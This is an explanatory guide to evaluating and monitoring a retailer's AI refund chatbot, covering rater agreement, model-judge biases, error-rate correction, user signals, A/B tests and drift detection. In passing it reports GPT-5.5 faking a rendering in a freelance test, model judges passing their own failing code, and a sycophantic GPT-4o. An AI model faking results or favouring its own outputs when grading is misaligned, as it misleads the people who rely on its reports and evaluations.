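| Measurement | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks | An employee compares the reply with the policy | The retailer checks for further messages about the order |
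| Metric | Share of clicks that are thumbs-up | Share of sampled replies with a wrong return period | Share of customers who don't write again within a week |
| Criterion | At least 85% | At most one in 500 | At least 90% |
| The 90-day answer about the kettle | Success | Failure | Success |

If the retailer averaged these metrics into one helpfulness score, a rise in happy customers could hide a rise in wrong refunds. Some qualities are hard to measure even on their own. Van der Maden and colleagues report that Google's NotebookLM team found both yes-or-no ratings and rating scales inadequate for judging whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining.

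What a score means depends on the criterion used. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It graded the results against a *rubric*, a list of things that good work must do, using the standard it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the rubric items on average. The paper still counts every task as failed, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmarks, met the standard for employees.

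### Agreement between raters

Suppose two employees read the same 100 replies and mark each one acceptable or wrong.

| | Second rater: acceptable | Second rater: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: acceptable | 85 | 5 |
| First rater: wrong | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 replies, which sounds good. But each of them marks 90% of the replies acceptable, so two people who handed out marks at random in those proportions would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieve:

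kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This gives (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table also shows the problem, since both raters marked only five replies as wrong, out of 15 that at least one of them did.

Kappa depends on how common the errors are. If the raters had agreed on 45 acceptable and 45 wrong replies and disagreed on the other ten, five in each direction, they would also have agreed 90% of the time, but kappa would be 0.80. It is best to publish the whole table alongside kappa.

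When kappa is low, it makes sense to read the disputed replies before hiring more raters. One employee may be failing every reply that omits the exception for faulty goods, while the other checks only the return period. The retailer can fix that by adding a sentence to the instructions. Other disagreements remain even among experts. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of real professional tasks, experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time, according to the notes *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*.

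Human scoring also takes a lot of staff time. Detecting a three-point fall in the pass rate could take 870 cases, even when both versions answer the same questions, and that means scoring 1,740 replies. If two people each spend three minutes on every reply, the comparison takes 174 hours of work. A shop might manage that once or twice a year with its own staff, but a clinic that needs doctors to read the replies probably can't do it before every release.

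### Criteria drift

Raters also change their standards as they read. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after studying how practitioners grade a model's outputs. People need criteria to grade the outputs, but they work out some of those criteria only by grading. Van der Maden and colleagues list criteria drift and disagreement over what a construct means among the reasons human scores can be unreliable.

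In the refund example, an employee might start by passing every reply that gives the 30-day limit. The fortieth reply also explains that the limit doesn't apply to faulty goods. The employee realises that customers need to know this and fails later replies that leave it out. If the employee read the old version's replies on Monday and the new version's on Tuesday, the new version will look worse even if the two are equally good.

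If the retailer mixes the two versions in random order, without labels, drift in the rater's marking won't favour either of them. The retailer can also slip some of the first replies back in at the end to see whether the rater gives them the same marks.

The retailer can set its pass mark in advance, as the Utah team did for its chatbot about smoking, even if criteria drift means that raters discover some of their criteria only by reading answers. It can use a first batch of answers to settle what counts as a failure, then fix that definition and the number of failures it will tolerate before scoring a fresh batch. The first batch isn't a fair test, because the raters shaped the definition around it.

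### Setting up a model judge

A judge's prompt contains the customer's message, the assistant's reply, the question the judge must answer and the form its answer should take. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three common arrangements. In *pairwise comparison*, the judge sees two replies and picks the better one. In *direct assessment*, it scores one reply on a scale. In *rubric-based evaluation*, it answers yes or no to specific statements, such as "the reply gives no return period other than 30 days".

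Yes-or-no statements suit the refund assistant best because an employee can check each verdict. With a score of 7 out of 10, nobody can tell whether the judge marked the answer down for its tone or for a wrong date. There is still no standard method. RAND, an American research institute, tested five, including splitting a criterion into parts and letting software optimise the prompt.

The judge also needs the right reference text. Some teams give it the passages the assistant retrieved and ask whether they support the reply. In the kettle conversation, those passages included last winter's holiday page, so the judge could easily have rated the 90-day answer well supported. To detect that error, the judge needs the policy in force on the day, the date of delivery and the date of the conversation.

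Before relying on a judge, the retailer has to compare the judge's verdicts with human labels. Overall agreement is a poor measure when errors are rare. If 4% of replies are wrong, a judge that passes everything will match the labels from a perfect human rater 96% of the time. It is much more useful to measure *sensitivity*, the share of wrong replies that the judge flags, and *specificity*, the share of correct replies that it passes. If the judge flags 160 of 200 replies that people labelled wrong and passes 194 of 200 that they labelled correct, its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97.

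The retailer should not use these 400 replies to improve the judge's prompt, because the judge would then perform better on them than on new ones. If the wrong replies came from customer complaints, they may be unusually easy to spot, in which case the judge's sensitivity on ordinary traffic is lower than 0.80.

### Position, length and the judge's own answers

In 2023, early research on model judges found high agreement with people. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), the same research also found that the judges were influenced by the order and length of the replies, and favoured their own outputs.

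A judge comparing two replies may show *position bias*, favouring whichever comes first. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it one of the most extensively studied biases, and it is among the easiest to control. Pombal and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted it as a tie if the judge picked different winners. This doubles the number of judgements, and it doesn't help if the judge favours a reply for some other bad reason.

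Length is harder to deal with, because a longer reply may be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by another team in which long medical answers kept their high scores even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A retailer that chooses prompts by a judge's score could end up with an assistant that buries the 30-day rule in four paragraphs. The retailer can test whether length affects the judge by adding a few harmless sentences to replies that people have already marked and checking whether the judge's verdicts change.

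*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answer first may have written the best answer. Ansari and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers took the average rank given by the seven other judges and subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it.

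On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did, and all eight models showed this bias. It persisted without a scoring rubric, and naming the model that wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large. No doctors judged the answers in the study, so it can't show which individual rankings were right. But the judges can't all have ranked their own answers correctly, because the eight answers share eight places and the differences would average zero if they had.

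Model judges still favor their own replies when they score against specific yes-or-no criteria. Pombal and colleagues tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a reply follows an instruction to write without commas. When a reply failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it. On a programming test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. On the instruction test, the bias was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, but the reference there was a vote among five judges rather than doctors' opinions.

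Using a more capable model as the judge may not reduce its bias toward its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

Researchers disagree about how much of this self-preference is real favouritism. A model that can't solve a maths problem may write a wrong answer and then fail to see the error, just as it might miss the same error in anyone else's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for judge quality by comparing judges with models of similar ability. On a set of maths problems, this removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, seven of 11 models still showed a significant bias.

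If the retailer's assistant misunderstands the holiday terms and the judge runs on the same model, the judge may well make the same mistake and pass the reply. Hiding which model wrote the reply won't help with that, but using a judge from a different company might. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as its members and less biased, though some bias remained.

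### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge from the refund example, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, flags 6% of replies. The true share of wrong replies is not 6%, because the judge misses some wrong replies and flags some correct ones. The flags come from both groups:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity). Solving for the true rate gives

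true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund assistant, this is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published the formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

The table shows what happens to 10,000 replies at this error rate, and at a lower one.

| True error rate | Wrong replies flagged | Wrong replies missed | Correct replies flagged | Share of flags that are false |
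|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 312 | 78 | 288 | 48% |
| 1% | 80 | 20 | 297 | 79% |

The judge is equally good in both rows. As the assistant improves, it gives fewer wrong replies, but the judge still flags about 3% of the correct ones, which are far more numerous. When 1% of replies are wrong, about four in five flags are therefore false. Without the correction, changes also look smaller than they are. If the true rate of wrong replies doubled from 1% to 2%, the flagged rate would rise only from 3.8% to 4.5%.

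The corrected figure is an estimate, and its uncertainty can be large. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a confidence interval that accounts for chance in both the replies the judge scored and the replies people labelled. Before some small adjustments, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / (*a* + *b* − 1)²

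where *p* is the flagged rate among *n* scored replies, *t* is the corrected error rate, *a* and *b* are the sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of wrong and correct replies that people labelled.

With 10,000 scored replies, and 200 labelled replies of each kind, the 95% interval for the refund assistant runs from 0 to 6.5%. Scoring a million replies would barely narrow it, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity. If the judge made two or three more mistakes on the 200 correct replies, the estimate would change a great deal. If people label 2,000 correct replies instead, the interval shrinks to between 2.7% and 5.0%. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide which kind needs more.

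The retailer could make a single estimate without the judge. If people read 400 replies drawn at random, they could estimate a 3.9% error rate to within about two percentage points, which is narrower than the first interval. The judge becomes worthwhile when the retailer can reuse the same labels to estimate the error rate every week or for each product. Lee and colleagues also find that a judge-based estimate is more precise than one from human labels alone only for certain combinations of the true rate, sensitivity and specificity.

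The formula has other limits. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula's statistical behaviour by assuming that the labelled replies and the scored replies are independent samples. The formula can't work if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags wrong and correct replies at the same rate. The formula also assumes that the human labels are correct. If two employees disagree about one reply in ten, the retailer has to settle those cases by a fixed rule before using the formula, and the result will depend on that rule.

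### When the correction stops working

Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased under some differences between the labelled replies and live traffic that bias other methods. The share of wrong replies can differ, because the equation for the flagged rate is solved for that share, but the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both. With a chatbot, these can change for many reasons.

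After Christmas, customers ask more about gifts, for which the policy has more exceptions. Suppose the judge wrongly flags more of the correct replies to these questions, so its specificity drops from 0.97 to 0.94, while the true error rate remains 3.9%. The judge now flags 8.9% of replies. Correcting this figure with the old specificity gives an estimated error rate of 7.6%, so the retailer would think that its error rate had nearly doubled.

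A change of language can hide errors instead. If the true error rate is the same in Spanish but the judge catches only half of the wrong replies, it flags 4.8% of Spanish replies, and the correction gives an estimated error rate of 2.4%. The Spanish version would look better than the English one because the judge misses more errors in Spanish.

These examples are invented, but the accuracy of model judges does vary a lot between tasks. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, one large Qwen model correctly judged 89% of the criteria about following instructions and 65% of those about code. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also describes the reliability of model judges as mixed, and warns that their biases may depend on the type of response, the scoring method and the subject. It proposes a statistical model that lets researchers analyse these effects together with the scores.

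A new version of the judge may score the same answers differently, even if its prompt stays the same. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that models trained to have different characters gave different scores to identical stories. A supplier that makes its next model stricter or more agreeable could therefore suddenly change the retailer's measured error rate. Changing the assistant can also make the scores less reliable, since the judge may be worse at recognising the new assistant's mistakes.

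The retailer should therefore use a dated version of the judge and rescore the labelled replies whenever it changes the judge's model or prompt. It also needs new labels when the assistant changes, and separate labels for each major language and topic. A corrected rate below zero suggests that the specificity estimate is wrong. For example, if the judge flags only 2% of replies, the formula gives −1.3%, probably because the true specificity has risen above 0.97 or the original estimate was too low.

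### What each method is good for

The strongest arguments for model judges are scale and speed. A judge can score all of a day's conversations overnight. It also applies the same written instructions to every reply, while an employee's strictness may vary from day to day. According to the notes on GDPval, its automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. But the grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with experts less often on work by capable OpenAI models. The GDPval researchers "do not consider it a full substitute for industry expert graders", according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*.

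A judge may also be unable to carry out a proper check. The Decoder describes a test of freelance work in which GPT-5.5 faked a rendering. To notice the fake, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry, which is the kind of work that agents do badly. Similarly, a judge that reads only the chat can't tell whether the refund assistant issued the refund it promised.

Judges are very good at choosing which conversations people should read. At a true error rate of 1%, the 377 flagged replies out of 10,000 contain 80 wrong ones, whereas employees would find about four by reading 377 replies at random. The false flags take up some of their time but do customers no harm. Acting on the same list automatically would be a mistake. If the retailer sent a correction to every customer with a flagged reply, it would be telling about four in five of them that a correct answer was wrong.

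A judge can also compare two versions of the assistant. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, the difference in flagged rates is 0.77 times the true difference, so with enough cases the judge will still rank the better version first. That assumption is doubtful if one version writes longer replies or runs on the judge's own model. A retailer choosing between suppliers should use a judge from neither and have people read a sample of the replies on which the two versions differ.

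The judge in this example is not accurate enough for a strict target. Suppose the retailer allows one wrong return period in 500 replies and the assistant just meets that target. Among 10,000 replies, the judge would flag 16 wrong ones and about 299 correct ones, so a small change in its specificity could affect the number of flagged replies more than a change in the assistant would. An ordinary program that extracts the return period and compares it with the policy would probably work better.

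People still have to find the failures that nobody has thought of, because a model judge checks only for what its prompt specifies. A judge prompted to check ChatGPT's replies for accuracy, for example, would probably not have reported that they mentioned goblins more often. An employee who reads 50 random conversations a week might notice such a change, and can then add a question about it to the judge's prompt. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question, and the right balance will depend on how much harm a wrong answer can do.

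## Monitoring live conversations: user signals, comparisons and alarms

Customers give the retailer evidence about its refund assistant when they click thumbs up or down, ask again, give up or phone the shop. These *user signals* cost almost nothing to collect, but each is a *proxy*, something the retailer can measure in place of whether the answer was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 research papers, tool websites and studies of practitioners. Fifteen of these sources describe late or missing ground truth as a problem. Proxies are the usual substitute, and the review lists their reliability as an open problem.

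### What customers do after an answer

Few customers rate an answer, and those who do are not typical, so ratings can misrepresent satisfaction, which is how operators usually read them. Suppose 18,000 of the day's 20,000 customers are satisfied and one in 150 of them clicks thumbs-up, while one in 25 of the 2,000 dissatisfied customers clicks thumbs-down. The retailer receives 120 good ratings and 80 bad ones, so 60% of its ratings are good although 90% of its customers are satisfied. If a redesigned button leads one in 100 satisfied customers to click instead, the share of good ratings rises to 69% with no change in the answers.

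*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a live product whose ratings implied that 34% of its answers were good, while the corrected estimate was 83%. One standard correction, *post-stratification*, sorts conversations into groups such as returns, deliveries and product questions, estimates quality within each group, and weights the results by each group's share of all conversations. This helps when people with delivery problems rate more often than people with product questions, but by itself it doesn't correct for angry customers rating more often than contented ones within the same group.

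Customers' messages are still worth reading, because an objection can contain information that a model judge fails to recognise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports experiments in which models resolved 9 to 32% more cases when they could use feedback from users, yet model judges often preferred the versions written without it.

A customer who asks the same question again in other words has probably not received a useful answer. Software can look for such repeats, or for irritation in the next message. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) scored the sentiment of programmers' follow-up messages to an AI assistant and found it associated with their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, though only about 32 messages had both a score and a click. Customers may also rephrase a question because the answer was correct but unwelcome. For example, a customer who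 learns that the kettle is too old to return may ask about unopened goods and then about store credit. Looking for repeats also misses errors like the false 90-day answer, which gives customers no reason to ask again.

A customer who abandons a chat may have given up or may have got the answer they needed. Someone who asks how long they have to return an item, reads "30 days from delivery" and closes the window leaves the same record as someone who quits in disgust. Counting where in the conversation people leave is more informative. For example, it is a bad sign if many people leave just after the assistant asks for the order number a third time.

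A chatbot should hand some conversations to a person at once, such as when a customer's kettle has given them an electric shock. Operators often treat a hand-over as a failure, though, because staff had to finish the job. The number of hand-overs also depends on the chatbot's design. If a retailer moves the "talk to a person" button into a menu, fewer customers will reach a person and more will be frustrated.

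Repeat contact is better evidence because it reflects what happened after the chat, but it can still make a good chat look bad or a bad one look good. A customer who correctly posts a toaster back may write again to ask whether it arrived, while a customer wrongly refused a refund for faulty goods may believe the refusal and not write again.

The share of chats closed without a human agent is often called the *containment rate*. Managers tend to like it because each such chat saves staff time. However, it counts customers who believed a wrong answer or gave up along with those who got the right answer, and a vendor may describe all of these chats as "resolved".

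A customer who believes the wrong 90-day answer gives it a thumbs-up, doesn't rephrase the question, finishes the chat, needs no hand-over and doesn't write again. The chat also counts as contained. If the same error reached 500 customers a day, all six measures might improve. The retailer therefore also needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether customers are pleased with the answer, such as the number of late refunds.

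### Comparing versions on live traffic

In an A/B test, the retailer should randomly assign each customer to one version, rather than assigning each message separately, so that nobody talks to both. Both groups shop in the same season and see the same sales, so a difference larger than chance would produce must come from the new version. This makes an A/B test the best way to learn how a change affects what customers do.

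An A/B test can compare only the measures the retailer has chosen. System prompt 38, which promised some people 90 days, would probably score higher than system prompt 37 in a test that used ratings. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o had a similar weakness. The team may also be tempted to check the results every day and stop as soon as a difference appears significant. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%, so the team should fix the length of the test beforehand or use a method that allows for repeated checks.

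A staged rollout mainly limits the damage a faulty version can do. If the new version gets 1% of traffic on its first day, 200 customers use it and perhaps two of them leave a rating. That is enough traffic to notice empty replies or a refund tool that always fails. If a fault affects one conversation in 500, there is only a 33% chance that it occurs that day, and someone still has to recognise it. A rollout that begins with employees or one country also gives a poor comparison with the old version, because those people may ask different questions from other users.

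In *silent running*, also known as shadow mode, the new version answers real messages, but nobody acts on its answers. Customers see only the old version's replies, and the retailer disconnects the new version's refund tool. The retailer can safely find wrong answers to current questions and measure speed and cost under real traffic. It can't learn how customers would react to the new version's answers, and, as in a replay test, the old version's replies influence every customer message after the first.

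A monitor can also run silently. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent system's daily digests for invented or garbled content. At first, its findings went into a report without affecting any score or alerting anyone. On its first run, it mistook the star ratings in about ten sources for meaningless filler, which would have raised a false alarm every day. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran silently for 26 days without an alarm.

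Before looking at the results, Wu wrote down three conditions for letting the monitor send alerts. It had to have no recurring false alarm left unfixed, it had to have caught at least one confirmed failure or completed a clean trial, and it had to use almost no resources on quiet days. The monitor met the second condition by completing a clean trial, so it went live before it had caught a real failure.

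### How many conversations it takes to notice a change

Suppose the rating form lets customers tick "the information was wrong", and for years 2.0% of rated chats have had that tick. The rate then rises to 2.4%. With a known baseline *p*₀ and a new rate *p*₁, the number of ratings needed for an 80% chance of detecting the rise, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

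For 2.0% and 2.4%, this gives about 10,000 ratings. If customers rate 1% of chats, the retailer needs about a million chats, or 50 days of traffic. An A/B test needs more, about 21,000 ratings for each version, because both rates are then uncertain. At the same response rate, that takes seven months of traffic. Collecting more ratings does not reveal the customers who believed a wrong answer and left no rating.

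A daily alarm on the same ticks is poor at detecting small changes. At 200 ratings a day, the retailer expects four ticks. An alarm set to go off at eight or more would sound on about one day in 20 with nothing wrong, and on about one day in nine after the rise to 2.4%, so staff would find it very hard to tell the two situations apart. If the rate tripled to 6%, the alarm would sound on about nine days in ten. Daily alarms are therefore useful for sudden, large failures, but comparisons over weeks are better for small ones.

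False alarms also add up across measures. If the retailer watches 20 unrelated measures, each with a 5% daily risk of a false alarm, it should expect an average of one false alarm a day. Engineers who see too many false alarms stop responding to them. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 sources report trouble with thresholds or alert quality.

Harmful answers may be too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose employees read 1,000 randomly chosen chats and find no harmful answer. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *r*)^1000. That chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3%, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 60 harmful answers a day for the retailer. Statisticians call this the *rule of three* because the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of chats read.

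To lower the limit to one in 10,000, employees would have to read about 30,000 chats without finding a harmful answer, which would take 1,500 hours at three minutes per chat. The limit also assumes that readers recognise every harmful answer. If they catch only 80% of them, finding none in 1,000 chats gives a limit of about 0.37%.

### Writing an objective for answer quality

Unlike a target for speed, a service-level objective for correctness has to specify how someone will establish whether the service met it. The retailer might write:

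> In each 28-day window, at least 99.8% of replies that state a return period give the correct one under the policy in force that day. Two employees score a random sample of 1,500 such replies and settle any disagreements before the result counts.

The objective specifies the kind of reply it covers, what counts as correct, the target, the period and the scorers. It needs scored samples because the server records a wrong reply as a success and the customer often doesn't notice the error. If the assistant states a return period 140,000 times in 28 days, the target allows 280 errors. The retailer can only estimate how much of this error budget has been used from a sample, which should contain about three errors if all 280 occur.

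This makes the result hard to interpret. A sample with no errors would be good evidence that the assistant meets the target, but an assistant with half the permitted error rate would produce one only 22% of the time. An assistant exactly on target has about an 18% chance of showing five or more errors. The retailer has to decide in advance whether five errors should stop new releases or lead to a larger sample.

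A program can check every reply against a rule as simple as the return period, and employees can use their sample to find errors the program misses. A looser target is more realistic for qualities that only people can judge, such as whether a refusal was clear and fair. If 2% of 1,000 scored replies fail, the margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points.

### Three kinds of drift

An alarm may go off although nobody has released anything. Each of the three kinds of drift calls for a different check.

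| What changes | Example | How to look for it | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | After Christmas, more people ask about gifts without receipts | Compare the share of chats on each topic with the same weeks last year | A familiar topic with a new complication |
| Answers | The assistant begins to give 90 days for the same question | Send the same prompts regularly and compare the replies | Questions outside the set of prompts |
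| Correct facts | The retailer shortens the return period to 14 days | Make every policy change trigger a review of the help pages and tests | A change that nobody reports |

A shift in what customers ask does no harm if the assistant answers the new questions well. Changes in the correct facts are the easiest to overlook, because customers and the assistant may behave as before. Specialists call this *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between an input and its correct output. Only two of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues monitor it, fewer than for any other property.

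### Fixed panels of repeated prompts

A *fixed panel* is a set of identically worded prompts that an operator sends at regular intervals. Because the prompts stay the same, any shift in the answers must come from the chatbot or from chance. The prompts don't need agreed answers, since the operator compares each reply with earlier ones. The retailer could send its panel through the whole refund assistant and also directly to the supplier's model. If only the assistant's answers change, the cause is probably in the retailer's own prompt, documents or software.

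The operator first has to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 1,506 opinion-poll questions. The answer changed on 27% of them. When they ran the same version twice, the answer changed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only a small part of the difference between versions.

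A panel can also be too small to detect much. If a panel has 100 prompts and about five answers usually differ between runs, chance alone will produce eight or more differences in roughly one run out of eight, so the panel can't reliably detect an update that alters three answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) surveys five earlier studies of changing models and notes that none of them gives the size of change it could have detected.

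Prompts have to stay the same when a chatbot's answers are compared over time. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked several chatbots to score a list of items every day in the weeks before the American midterm elections. Scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. But the two daily runs used identical prompts, while the order of the items changed from day to day, so some of the apparent drift may come from the change in order.

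Harada (2026), in *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, proposes checking a chatbot with a panel of prompts, much as a hospital laboratory checks its instruments with control samples. ChatGPT 5.4 received 190 prompts, each asking it to imagine two things as solids and choose the harder one. The things were either materials, such as steel and marshmallow, or ideas, such as justice and death. The model gave the same answer for all 64 repeated pairs, but a broader change to the wording of the task reversed its choice in three of 36 comparisons.

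The ChatGPT panel ran on a single day, so Harada showed that the baseline is repeatable but not that the method can detect drift. It is also unclear whether a model that starts to rank death as softer than porcelain would talk differently to a bereaved patient. A retailer would do better to use questions like the ones its customers ask.

Operators need panels even when the supplier offers a fixed model name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) ran the same tests twice on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, about seven weeks apart and under the same model name. The effect of option order roughly halved, and the model began to refuse two questions about veterinary matters. Another bias, which depended on the verb in the question, was identical to three decimal places, so a panel that measured only this bias would have shown no change.

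Other reports of silent changes are harder to assess. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026), an effect was strong in May with a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as evaluator, but exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, and concluded that the supplier must have updated the model. A fault in their own software could also produce eight exact zeros. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the infrastructure may have changed. With so few runs, random variation explains that failure just as well.

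### Detecting a change from a single token

A cheaper method looks at probabilities instead of answers. Some suppliers return the *log probabilities* of the most likely next tokens, which are simply the logarithms of the model's probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record these values. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different values each time, so they collect several samples from each of two periods and compute

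*S* = (1/*k*) × Σ |average log probability of token *i* before − average after|

where the sum covers the *k* tokens that appear in the samples. They then shuffle all the samples into two random groups many times. If few of these random splits give a difference as large as *S*, the model has probably changed.

In tests on small models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. A method that compares longer replies would cost $146, and one that repeats 100 exam questions would cost $332. The researchers monitored 189 models and hosting services for over four months and found 37 likely changes at 29 of them. All but three involved models with published weights, which many companies host.

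The method can't show whether a change makes the answers better or worse, or even whether it affects them noticeably. New server hardware can trigger it. It also needs a supplier that returns log probabilities, which Chauvin and colleagues found for only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many suppliers. Other methods, such as the one in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), use ordinary output. A retailer could use either kind as a cheap hourly check and run its full panel when something appears to have changed.

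### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

The best-known study of drift also shows why drift needs to be measured carefully. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and many readers took the results as proof that ChatGPT was becoming less intelligent. In one test, the model had to think step by step and decide whether a number was prime, and in another it had to write short programs.

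The first version of the paper tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could therefore score perfectly by always answering "prime". They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so GPT-4 appeared to have improved greatly on their test.

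Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, little better than answering "composite" every time. Their breakdown of the answers shows how much the result depends on which numbers are tested.

| Numbers tested | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 98% correct | 2% correct |
| 500 composites chosen at random | 70% correct | Almost all correct |
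| 500 composites without small factors, from the reply | Almost all wrong | Almost all correct |

The March version probably did well on the random composites because many of them are even or end in five, which makes them easy to identify as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these easy cases. The March version therefore had a little skill at this task, though much less than its score on primes suggested.

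GPT-4's behaviour had certainly changed. Its replies to the prime questions averaged 638 characters in March and four in June. It had stopped working through the steps even though the prompt asked for them, which Narayanan and Kapoor also observed.

The scoring of the programming test hid an improvement in GPT-4's code. The share of answers that ran exactly as written fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, which many chat windows use to display code neatly, but which break software that runs the replies as written. Once the researchers removed everything that was not code, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%.

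Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's *capability*, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its *behaviour*, what it does with a particular one. They found no evidence of lost capability. This is convincing for the programming test and plausible for the prime-number test, where neither version of the model reliably carried out the calculation. The original paper's claim that behaviour changed also holds. James Zou, who co-wrote it, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether the models were improving or declining in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

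For an operator, a change in behaviour can do as much harm as a loss of capability. A company that ran GPT-4's code directly would have seen most of it fail in June, while one that already removed the formatting would have seen an improvement. A panel should therefore process replies as the product does and keep the format score separate from the correctness score. Willison (2023), who doubted that GPT-4 had become worse, thought the lack of release notes might matter more than any decline. The two versions had dated names, so developers could keep using the March version for a while, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months.

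### What monitoring tools cover

Many companies sell software for this work. Naveed and colleagues list 60 tools and divide a deployed system into five layers: data preparation, the model's path from input to output, an agent's steps, the servers, and the business that uses the results. None of their 94 sources covers monitoring of all five layers, and only eight cover four.

The 90-day answer shows why the gaps matter. The expired holiday page falls under the data layer, the faulty prompt under the model's path, the refund under the agent's steps, and the lost money under the business. A tool that monitors only the model's path could flag the strange reply without connecting it to the page or the refund. The tools are best at detecting problems and sending alerts. It is still mostly people who choose what to measure and find the cause. The problem the sources mention most often is the difficulty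 of locating a fault among connected parts.

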